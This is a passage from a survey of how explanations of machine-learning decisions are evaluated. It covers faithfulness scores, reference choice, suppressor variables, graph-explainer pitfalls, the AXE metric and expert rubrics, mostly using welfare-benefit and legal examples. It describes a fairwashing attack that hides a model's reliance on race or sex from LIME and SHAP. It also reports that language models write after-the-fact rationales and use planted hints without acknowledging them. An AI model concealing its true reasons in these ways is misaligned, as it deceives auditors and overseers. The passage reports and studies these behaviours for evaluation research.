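As with feature attributions, the result can depend on which values replace the removed inputs. Suppose a network follows the welfare rules exactly, with s = 1 for a refusal and s = 0 for an award. The evaluator replaces the woman's values with those of another claimant who meets the other five conditions. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (ideally 1), then sufficiency (ideally 0).

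| Claimant who supplies the values | "Distance, patient type" | "Distance, spouse, resources" |
|---|---|---|
| In-patient, 20 miles (approved) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Out-patient, 80 miles (approved) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Out-patient, 20 miles (refused) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The faulty explanation scores perfectly with values from the first claimant, because patient type stays the same and distance alone reverses the decision, but it fails completely with values from the second. The correct explanation scores well with both of these approved claimants but fails on comprehensiveness with the third, because changing both inputs still produces a refusal. An evaluator should therefore use several approved claimants who qualify in different ways.

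The third row also shows that replacing a second input can undo the effect of replacing the first. Replacing distance lowers the refusal score from 1 to 0, and then replacing patient type raises it back to 1. *CID* (2025), which applies both measures to tables of data, notes that interactions and correlations between inputs can cause such reversals.

Neither measure penalises unnecessary inputs. An explanation that listed all 12 inputs would score perfectly for either approved claimant, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same length.

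### Why faithfulness scores disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can contradict one another. The proof is a small example with four inputs and a model score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions compete, and the evaluator takes the top two inputs of each:

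| Importance values | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but it does worst on sufficiency because inputs 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 by themselves. Inputs 3 and 4 have small effects when removed separately and a large effect when removed together.

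The paper contains no experiment, so it does not show how often such conflicts occur. Other work suggests that they are common. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to written explanations from four language models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. The tests gave opposite results for 48% of explanations on average, with a range of 36% to 54% across the models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the explainer ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

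Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts come more from ambiguity in the explanations than from measurement error. The measures share the idea that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but an explanation such as "distance and patient type" could mean that the refusal depended on these inputs, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. They rewrite eight existing measures in a common form to show that each involves choosing which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results.

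Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the notice that US lenders send after refusing credit. The Wells Fargo procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. They conclude that the law and the purpose of the notice support a reference profile close to the approval limit, because applicants need to know where they fell short. The procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a more favourable one.

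They find the treatment of interactions harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the interacting factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone also has a flaw. When either of two faults would be enough for the outcome, as with answerability in Dutch tort law, changing just one has no effect, so neither gets credit.

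Shanklin and colleagues advise evaluators to choose a measure based on what the explanation will be used to claim, and to publish the choice and their reasons. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. The two approaches work well together if the evaluator decides in advance which measure will determine the verdict. For a welfare refusal, comprehensiveness suits a notice to claimants about what would have changed the decision, and sufficiency suits a file note used to justify the refusal to an auditor.

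## How the choice of reference changes the verdict

One evaluator can give an explanation full marks and another can give it none, even if both calculate correctly, because their scores measure agreement with different references.

### One award and three references

A 70-year-old woman claims Bench-Capon's welfare benefit and meets all six conditions. The network that decides her claim has learned the conditions on contributions, marriage to the patient, presence in the UK and capital, but it ignores age, distance and patient type. It correctly awards the benefit, and an explainer reports that she received it because she met exactly the four conditions the network learned.

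An evaluator could compare this explanation with the six generating rules, with the four conditions the network applies, or with a benefits officer's opinion that age is decisive. The scores below are counts of conditions.

| Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rules | 1 | 4/6 | 0.80 | Does the explanation give the full legal basis for the award? |
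| The network's behaviour | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Does the explanation describe how the network decided? |
| The officer's opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Would this officer give the same reason? |

The explanation lacks two conditions because the network lacks them, not because the explainer made a mistake. A developer who saw only the 0.80 might replace the explainer when the network needs retraining.

The officer's zero is harder to interpret. Age is one of six conditions that every successful claimant must meet. About 62% of randomly generated claimants fail the age condition, and 81% fail the contributions condition. But the officer may be thinking of the claims that reach the office, where age could matter more. The evaluator should ask what "decisive" means before treating the zero as a fault in the explanation.

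Two other explanations of the same award show that the reference can also change which explanation wins:

| Explanation | F1 against the rules | F1 against the network | F1 against the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four conditions the network learned | 0.80 | **1.00** | 0 |
| All six conditions | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Age alone | 0.29 | 0 | **1.00** |

Averaging the columns would rank the explanation with all six conditions first, at 0.70 against 0.60 for the one with four, even though it includes two conditions that the network never applied.

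### Faithfulness scores and lawyers' verdicts in human rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, found a similar conflict in real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. They then used two methods to select passages as the reasons for each prediction, and a lawyer judged the passages.

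Namazov and colleagues first had to correct the labels. Earlier datasets had counted a case as "no violation" even if the court had declared it inadmissible and never decided it. Removing such doubtful cases eliminated nearly four-fifths of the supposed non-violations in one dataset. They therefore built a new collection from the court's database and trained the classifier on 1,573 violations and 1,573 non-violations, reaching an F1 score of 0.77.

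The two extraction methods work as follows:

- **MaRC** searches for a mask that hides part of the text. The visible part should lead the classifier to the same prediction and the hidden part should not. The method also favours keeping or hiding neighbouring words together.
- **ISR** scores the words in seven ways, including LIME, DeepLIFT and random numbers. For each case, it keeps the passages that do best when it compares the classifier's output on masked and complete text.

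Namazov and colleagues measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with higher scores better for both. Suppose the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.9 for the full text and 0.5 when every word is masked. A sufficiency of 0.61 means that keeping only the selected passages recovers 61% of this difference, giving a probability of about 0.74. A comprehensiveness of 0.78 means that deleting those passages removes 78% of the difference, lowering the probability to about 0.59.

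A lawyer, expert A, also selected passages from ten cases without seeing the court's conclusions. Another lawyer, expert B, then read only the passages from each source, 30 documents in all. Expert B decided whether each document supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to establish one.

| Who or what selected the text | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Classifier's F1 on the selected text | Documents that satisfied expert B |
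|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 3 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1 of 10 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | – |
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | – |
| Expert A | – | – | – | 8 of 10 |

(Attention weights are numbers inside the classifier that control how much each word contributes to the next step of its calculation.)

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of all the methods tested, yet expert B found its passages both unsupportive and insufficient in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's in nine. Both references rank MaRC above ISR, so the choice of reference wouldn't matter to an evaluator choosing between the two methods, but it would matter to one deciding whether MaRC was good enough for lawyers.

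MaRC's faithfulness scores also need some caution because its search directly optimises sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On the F1 measure, which depends on whether the classifier reaches the right verdict from the selected text, MaRC was only slightly better than random scores. Attention weights did nearly as well as the full text on F1, despite their low faithfulness scores.

### Why the lawyer rejected the passages

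Many of the machine-selected passages were broken fragments, such as "stated that, based", nouns without verbs, and dates with no event attached. Sometimes a passage stopped just before the decisive legal fact. Expert B said ISR had selected random words from a Russian case about a flat.

Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them and kept the order of events, which matters in cases about the length or fairness of a trial. Expert A selected 91 passages, compared with 108 for ISR and 168 for MaRC. These passages totaled 3,959 tokens (word pieces), against 5,183 for MaRC, so the lawyer did not succeed simply by including more text.

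Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. The fragments are limited evidence for this, because the extraction methods determined where each one began and ended. The classifier might respond to a legally important sentence while the extractor returns only three words from the middle of it. An evaluator could test this by expanding every fragment to its full sentence or paragraph and asking the lawyer again. If the lawyer still rejected the passages, the problem would more likely be the classifier's reasons than the extraction.

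With ten cases and one expert judging them, the study is also too small to give precise rates. The difference between MaRC and ISR comes from two documents. The difference between MaRC and expert A is more convincing because expert A's passages satisfied expert B in all three cases where MaRC's did and in five others. Expert B's answers on support and sufficiency were identical for all 30 documents, so the second question added little information. All ten cases involved violations, so the study didn't test whether expert B would also accept persuasive passages from cases without one. Another lawyer might have judged differently, since lawyers often disagree about which words in these cases matter.

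Namazov and colleagues tried to replace expert B with three small language models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and the legal-text model SaulLM). Each model judged the documents at three settings of randomness, and its majority answer was used as its verdict. On sufficiency, Llama agreed most with expert B, with a kappa of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.57). On support, SaulLM agreed most, with a kappa of 0.23 (−0.10 to 0.54). Showing the models examples of expert B's verdicts did not improve either figure.

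Llama reached its 0.29 by labelling 27 of the 30 documents insufficient. It accepted only three of the 12 that expert B accepted, so it would have been little use for finding good explanations. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Inputs that help a model but are unrelated to the label

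Expert and model-based references can also conflict even when the explainer, the model and the expert are all right. This happens with suppressor variables, inputs that help a model only by cancelling noise.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two inputs. The label is a signal z, which is either 1 or −1. The first input contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains the same noise alone:

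x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

The best model subtracts the second input from the first, which leaves the signal:

x₁ − x₂ = z

Four cases show how this works:

| Label z | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

On its own, x₂ doesn't predict the label, because each of its values occurs once with each label. The sign of x₁ gives the wrong label in two of the four cases. The two inputs together always give the right label. The model gives them weights of 1 and −1, so an explainer that reports the size of the weights will rate them equally important.

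*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model can judge a patient's blood pressure better if it subtracts the normal level for that age. A doctor who sees age in the explanation may object, correctly, that the disease has nothing to do with age. The explanation is still accurate, because the model does use the patient's age.

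The weight on a suppressor can even exceed the weight on the informative input. In a more general version of the example, Wilming and colleagues let the noise in the two inputs have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio:

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

One illustration uses variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The ratio is then −1.01, so the unrelated input gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Including this unrelated input, a suppressor, raises the model's accuracy from about 87% to 97%. Selecting only the top-ranked input would therefore keep the suppressor and discard the informative input.

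### Whether an explainer should report a suppressor

Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement called the statistical association property. An explainer has this property if it marks an input as important only when that input is statistically associated with the label:

xⱼ is marked as important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

Many popular explainers lack it. Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give importance to the suppressor. Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy, can too. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same problem with SHAP, Anchors and several others.

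Common faithfulness tests do not catch this. Removing x₂ makes the model worse, so the tests reward an explainer for naming it.

The methods that gave the suppressor no importance use information about how the inputs vary together. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the four cases above, this is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) explains the difference by distinguishing the weights needed to recover a signal, here (1, −1), from how the signal appears in the inputs, here (1, 0).

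Whether the suppressor, age, belongs in an explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. Changing only the age in a patient's record changes the model's prediction. But if the patient really were older, their normal blood pressure would be higher too, and the two changes would cancel out in the model. A developer who wants to know how entering the wrong age would affect the prediction needs to see age in the explanation, but including it would mislead a researcher looking for signs of the disease.

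Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about discrimination. A hiring model that gives weight to sex may use it to predict performance or to remove a sex-related difference from another input. An auditor cannot tell from an importance value which of these the model is doing.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, by contrast, want an explanation to describe how the model produces its prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. By that standard, an explanation that leaves out the suppressor is wrong. The two positions are compatible as long as evaluators say whether their reference describes the model or the relationship between the inputs and the label. But Haufe and colleagues argue that a description of the model alone cannot serve most of the purposes people want explanations for, such as finding faults in data or choosing a treatment.

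The statistical association property that Wilming and colleagues require has a serious weakness when inputs work together. Among welfare claimants who meet the other five conditions, distance alone is unrelated to eligibility if the two patient types are equally common. An explainer with this property could therefore never mark distance as important, even though distance and patient type together decide these claims. Pattern would give distance a covariance of zero. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only linear data and a definition that considers one input at a time.

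It is also unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. The 2021 simulation study describes their effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Real suppressors usually have at least a slight relationship with the label, and Wilming and colleagues say that the correct importance value is uncertain in such cases. An evaluator can still check for the problem by measuring each important input's association with the label. If an input has no association, it may be a suppressor or part of a combination such as distance and patient type, so an expert's objection to it does not yet show that the explainer is wrong.

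### Five pitfalls with graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by links, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Researchers often test explainers for graph neural networks by planting a small pattern, called a motif, in a larger graph. The motif determines the label and serves as the reference explanation.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) recommended synthetic tests of this kind but found that the existing ones did not compare explainers fairly. The list below gives the pitfalls they identified, as summarised in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), with a check for each.

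| Pitfall | How it misleads | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Default answers | A network can tell motif A from motif B by looking only for B and otherwise answering "A". No explainer can then find A in its reasoning. | Remove A and see whether the answer changes. |
| Redundant evidence | The network needs only part of the motif, so a faithful explanation looks incomplete. | Accept any part that is enough for the prediction. |
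| Trivial explanations | The motif consists of the nodes nearest to the one being classified. A method that always returns the nearest nodes scores well without examining the network. | Score this simple method too. |
| Weak network | The network has not learned the motif, and the explainer gets the blame. | Test the network first. |
| Unsuitable network design | The design forces the network to use other parts of the graph, so a faithful explanation includes them. | Repeat the test with another design. |

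One of the most common motifs, a five-node "house" made of a square with a triangle on top, contains redundant evidence. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. An explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower for omitting two nodes that the network did not need. The proposed remedy is to search for the smallest motif that produces the network's prediction and use that as the reference. This reference is specific to one network, so an evaluator must repeat the search for each network and can no longer use the reference to judge whether the network learned the intended rule.

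The same thing could easily happen in chemistry. Suppose chemists consider a molecule harmful if it has a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached. If nitro groups in the data occur only on such rings, a network can ignore the ring. An explanation that highlights only the nitro group would then be completely faithful but would recall only 3 of the 9 atoms in the chemists' reference. To find out which reference is fair, the evaluator needs molecules with a nitro group but no ring.

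*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) responds to these criticisms with ShapeGGen, a program that generates graphs and reference explanations. It is designed to prevent redundant explanations, weak networks and trivially correct answers, which a generator can control because it creates the graphs from scratch. With real molecules, the evaluator has to check separately whether the network has learned the chemists' rule.

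The two kinds of reference can agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explainers on three datasets with known motifs, both against those motifs and by whether each explanation was necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction. The two sets of scores had a strong positive correlation. One would expect this when networks have learned the intended motifs, but the scores may not agree for a network that has found a shortcut.

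### Different rules that fit the same decisions

Default answers are also a pitfall with legal rules. *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) introduced HeRo, the program that produced accurate welfare rules but left out the contributions condition. Finding the best set of rules with exceptions is too slow in practice, so HeRo searches for a good approximation.

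HeRo's rules award the benefit by default and list reasons to refuse it. If such rules covered all six conditions, they would make the same decisions as Bench-Capon's:

Refuse ⇔ ¬C1 ∨ ¬C2 ∨ ¬C3 ∨ ¬C4 ∨ ¬C5 ∨ ¬C6

However, the two versions lead to different explanations. Bench-Capon's rules justify an award with six satisfied conditions, while the default version needs only the absence of any reason for refusal. An evaluator who expected six conditions would mark the second explanation as empty. Steging and colleagues suggest that looking for a reason to refuse may be the better approach.

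Rules without the contributions condition can still be accurate. If they contain the other five conditions exactly, they should make about 200 / 2⁵ ≈ 6 errors on the 2,400 training claims by Bench-Capon's formula for missed refusals, an accuracy of about 99.7%.

A claimant who has paid three contributions and has £5,000 in capital can be refused for two valid reasons under the full rules, but only for her capital under the incomplete rules. An explanation that names her missing contributions is therefore correct by the full rules and wrong by the incomplete ones.

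Anyone can look up the right answer for the invented benefit, but an evaluator who derives reference rules from past decisions alone has no answer to check them against. The rules may be incomplete even if they are highly accurate on those decisions. The evaluator could derive several sets of rules with different programs, look for cases where they give different reasons, and ask an expert to settle those cases.

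### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Models, like rules, can differ in how they decide even when they perform about equally well on the same task. A group of such models is called a Rashomon set. Such sets arise because the data rarely contain enough unusual cases to rule out all but one way of deciding.

The welfare data show how large the group can be. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six conditions, and by Bench-Capon's calculation, a network that applied any one of these combinations would be 99.0% accurate on the ordinary claims. One network might ignore age and distance, and another capital and contributions.

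When all 15 networks are scored against a fixed reference of six conditions, the full list scores best for every network, even though it is false for all of them. A faithful explanation scores 0.80 each time, so the score doesn't help someone choose between the networks. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make this objection to fixed references in general in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They argue that explanations should reveal differences between such models, and that a fixed reference encourages explainers that hide them.

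The objection applies only if the evaluator wants to know how a particular model works. If the evaluator wants to know whether explanations state the law correctly, the reference should be the same for every model.

### AXE: scoring explanations without reference rules

In an earlier paper, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, proposed three principles for scoring feature attributions:

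- **Local contextualization.** The score should not always favour the same explanation for every case.
- **Model relativism.** The score should not always favour the same explanation for every model.
- **On-manifold evaluation.** The score should not depend on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the real data.

They argue that comparisons with a fixed reference violate local contextualization or model relativism, and that tests that alter the inputs violate on-manifold evaluation. Part of their argument is more about coarse scores than about references. In their example, the reference is a linear model's weights, 0.7 and 0.3. Scores based on rank or sign would stay the same if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, but a score that compared the values themselves would reflect the difference.

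Their alternative is AXE, short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation". It treats an explanation as good if the inputs it ranks highest help to predict the model's output. For each case, AXE works in four steps:

1. Take the n inputs to which the explanation gives the largest values, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k other cases in the dataset that are most similar on those inputs alone.
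3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original case.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

The final score is the share of cases with a correct prediction. For a single case, Rawal and colleagues also report the share of neighbours with the same output. They applied this to a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes, using four inputs and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. This ranking is fragile because each step of 0.2 represents only one neighbour.

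The main test of AXE involved fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack that exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. The model bases its predictions for real cases on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, but uses a harmless feature, called a foil, for inputs that look artificial. The explainer then reports the foil as the most important feature.

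They built ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime, and wrote explanations that each named one input. A good score should rank the explanation naming the protected characteristic above those naming the foils. They compared AXE with two scores computed by altering inputs. PGI is based on changes to the inputs listed as important in an explanation, and PGU on changes to the others.

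| Score | Models for which the true explanation beat every foil |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 |

AXE gave the true explanation between 0.96 and 1.00 and the foils between 0.68 and 0.77. The 2026 paper reports the same ten results.

This is strong evidence that AXE resists this particular attack, but the task was made easier because each model relied on a single characteristic and each explanation named a single input. A real model may combine several inputs, and then the choice of n matters. Among welfare claimants who meet the other five conditions, an explanation that names only distance would score about 0.5, because half the neighbours at any distance have the other patient type. Adding patient type would raise the score to nearly 1. Rawal and colleagues suggest averaging over all values of n, which avoids choosing one but mixes good and bad results.

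AXE also has some weaknesses that follow directly from its four steps:

- It rewards inputs that predict the output, whether or not the model used them. If bus fares rise steadily with distance, an explanation that names the fare will score as well as one that names distance, even for a network that never sees the fare as relevant.
- It ignores signs, so an explanation that says a long distance helped the claimant can score as well as one that says it hurt her.
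- A high score may mean little when one output is much more common. If a network refuses 90% of claims, neighbours chosen by an irrelevant input will usually predict "refuse" and be right about 90% of the time.
- Similarity depends on units. Unless the evaluator rescales the inputs, a difference of £100 in capital will outweigh a difference of 50 years in age.

The method is designed for tabular data, binary classifiers and feature attributions for single decisions, so it cannot score a written rule or a passage from a human rights case.

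A deeper problem with using AXE to distinguish equally accurate models is that it calculates scores from only the dataset, the explanation and the model's outputs. If two models give the same output for every case in the dataset, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both, however differently they work. The 15 welfare networks give nearly the same outputs. Each wrongly accepts about 25 of the 2,400 ordinary claims, so any two disagree on at most about 50.

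To tell these networks apart, an evaluator needs claims on which they disagree, such as those in the dedicated test sets. Many of these claims are rare in the ordinary data but still possible. Running AXE on them would let the score reflect the differences between the networks without using the artificial inputs that the fairwashing attack exploits.

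## Judging the written explanations of language models

Language models can explain a decision in ordinary sentences instead of importance values. An evaluator cannot score these sentences by counting inputs, because many wordings, and sometimes several different arguments, are correct. The text may also be unfaithful, since a model may refuse a claim for one reason and state another.

Evaluators usually handle variation in wording with a rubric, a list of expert-written criteria that a person or program uses to mark an answer. Like the welfare rules that determine who qualifies, a rubric is a set of expert-approved rules, but it lists what an explanation of the decision should contain.

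### A rubric for a refused claim

A 68-year-old man claims Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. He fails two of the six conditions, because he has £3,400 in capital and because his wife is an in-patient at a hospital 70 miles from his home. A benefits officer notices only the distance and writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the claim fails | 4 |
| Says that an in-patient's spouse must live less than 50 miles from the hospital | 8 |
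| Says that the claimant lives 70 miles away | 8 |
| Gives a reason that does not apply to the claimant | −8 |

score = points for the criteria that the answer meets / total of the positive points

The table shows how three answers would score under this rubric and under two attempts to fix it. All three answers say that the claim fails.

| Reasons in the answer | Original rubric | Capital added | Either reason accepted |
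|---|---|---|---|
| The 50-mile limit and his 70 miles | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The £3,000 limit and his £3,400 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The 50-mile limit, his 70 miles and two missed contributions (false) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The original rubric omits a correct reason for the refusal. An answer that cites only the capital limit is true and justifies the refusal, but it scores a third as much as an answer that includes an invented fact about contributions.

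The obvious fix is to add two 8-point criteria, one for the capital limit and one for the man's capital. The positive points then total 36, and an answer with one good reason gets 20 of them. The other fix is to give the same 16 points for any failed condition and the fact that shows it.

Which repair is better depends on the standard for judging the explanation. One failed condition is enough to justify a refusal, so an officer checking the decision should accept either reason. But if the man moved closer to the hospital, he would still have too much capital. A notice telling him what would have to change therefore needs both reasons, and by that standard 0.56 is a fair score for an explanation that gives only one.

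No criterion in any version refers to the model, so all nine scores would be the same even if the model had refused the man because of his age.

### How professionals wrote 19,356 criteria

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a public set of 1,100 questions in law and finance. They recruited 182 professionals to work on it. Those who worked on law had a law degree, and those who worked on finance had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience.

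Each rubric went through four steps:

1. A professional wrote a question that practitioners or their clients might really ask, in some cases after a conversation with a language model.
2. The same person wrote 10 to 30 criteria. For each one, they chose a level from "critically important" to "critically detrimental" and then a weight between −10 and 10.
3. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and a program checked that the criteria followed the drafting rules.
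4. An independent expert agreed or disagreed with each finished criterion.

The drafting rules require each criterion to test one thing, to be either true or false of an answer, and to include everything a marker needs. "States the correct distance limit" would break the last rule because the marker would have to know the limit already, but "States that the limit is 50 miles" would be acceptable.

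The independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This suggests that few criteria are wrong, but it doesn't show that few are missing, because the experts judged a finished list. They could have approved every line of the officer's rubric without noticing that it omitted the capital limit. An evaluator can look for omissions by asking another expert to answer the question before seeing the rubric, then marking that answer against it. If a good answer scores 0.20, the rubric probably lacks a valid line of argument.

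*MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations in China, addresses the risk that a rubric copies one doctor's answer too closely. A language model drafts criteria from a physician's original reply to the patient. Physicians then revise or remove criteria that are too specific to that reply, because several replies could be clinically appropriate.

Criteria can also be too easy to meet. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests summaries of clinical evidence, checks for this by giving its automatic marker an empty answer, which must fail every criterion. The rubrics in its November 2026 version are the author's drafts, and physicians are still reviewing them, so they do not yet count as expert-approved.

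Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models. The best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, falling to 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the questions. That half contains the questions on which the same models had the lowest average scores, so its low results are partly due to selection. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models in the study consistently scored better than the older ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

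The rubrics did reveal a fault that a test of final answers would miss. Models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or unclear reasoning.

### How far the markers agree

Marking 20 models against 19,356 criteria takes about 387,000 decisions, and Akyürek and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times. They therefore used a language model as the marker. To choose one, they compared three models with two experts on 101 of the questions:

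| Marker | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so they are reasonable substitutes for a single expert. However, the experts' own agreement is usually described as only moderate, and an automatic marker cannot resolve a disagreement between two lawyers about what a criterion means.

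Legal benchmarks have become more detailed since LegalBench, a collection of 162 tasks published in 2023. LegalBench graded written applications of a rule for correctness, meaning the text had no errors, and for analysis, meaning it drew inferences from the facts instead of only restating the rule and the result.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) similarly checks whether an answer covers each legal issue in a case and whether it reaches the right conclusion on that issue. Seven licensed Korean lawyers, in two groups that could not communicate, marked answers to 44 problems containing 300 issues. In the welfare example, distance and capital would be separate issues, so an answer that mentioned only distance would cover one of the two.

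In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts marked answers to 50 tasks. An automatic marker, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.36% of individual marks, with an average kappa of 0.589. At that rate, it would differ from the experts on three or four marks in a rubric with 17 criteria, the median for law in *PRBench*. That is enough to hide a small difference between two models on a single question. Averaging over many questions reduces the problem if the disagreements are random, but not if the marker is consistently more lenient towards one style of answer.

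Agreement between experts also depends on which model wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared how two groups of physicians marked 5,750 answers from 23 model runs on 250 medical cases. It measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and those it does not. For the three models with the highest agreement, macro F1 fell below 0.6 in only 5% to 7% of cases, compared with more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The difficult answers were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care, so physicians might disagree about whether the advice was clear enough.

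A rubric still helps an automatic marker considerably. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the marker's correlation with human experts' grades rose from 0.204 without a rubric to 0.627 with one. Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, because someone without financial expertise wrote the baseline prompt asking for quality scores. Human graders who used the rubric reached a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert, so the remaining errors came largely from the automatic marker rather than from vague criteria.

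### What a convincing rationale earns credit for

Rubrics mark the text of an explanation, so even perfect marking would leave open how the decision came about. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, develops this point for language models that explain people's decisions. Wang separates three achievements that researchers often treat as one:

| Achievement | Evidence that supports it |
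|---|---|
| Predicting a decision | The model's predictions match people's choices in new cases |
| Writing a rationale | Readers or experts find the account plausible and informative |
| Explaining a decision | Tests connect the account to what actually produced the decision and rule out weaker alternatives |

The main weaker alternative is a model that predicts decisions well and writes plausible rationales without identifying the actual reasons. Suppose a benefits officer habitually refuses anyone with an unpaid contribution, even though four paid contributions are enough. A language model learns to predict the officer's decisions and writes a rationale for each one from the published rules. Its predictions are accurate and lawyers like its rationales, but the rationales never mention the officer's habit.

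Wang sets four requirements for claiming that an account explains a decision. Researchers must say what the account is supposed to identify, such as a rule or the weight given to a fact. They must show that a made-up story would fail the same test. They must use evidence suited to that aim, for instance by changing a fact and observing the decision. And they must limit the claim to the tasks and people they tested.

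To test whether a language model makes up its rationales for a welfare officer's decisions, an evaluator can tell it that the officer awarded a benefit that the officer actually refused. If the model writes an equally fluent rationale for the award, its rationales follow whatever outcome it receives.

Language models sometimes justify their answers after the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini did this at a rate of 13% and Claude Haiku 3.5 at 7%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning at only 0.04%. These low rates apply to the particular questions in that study. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

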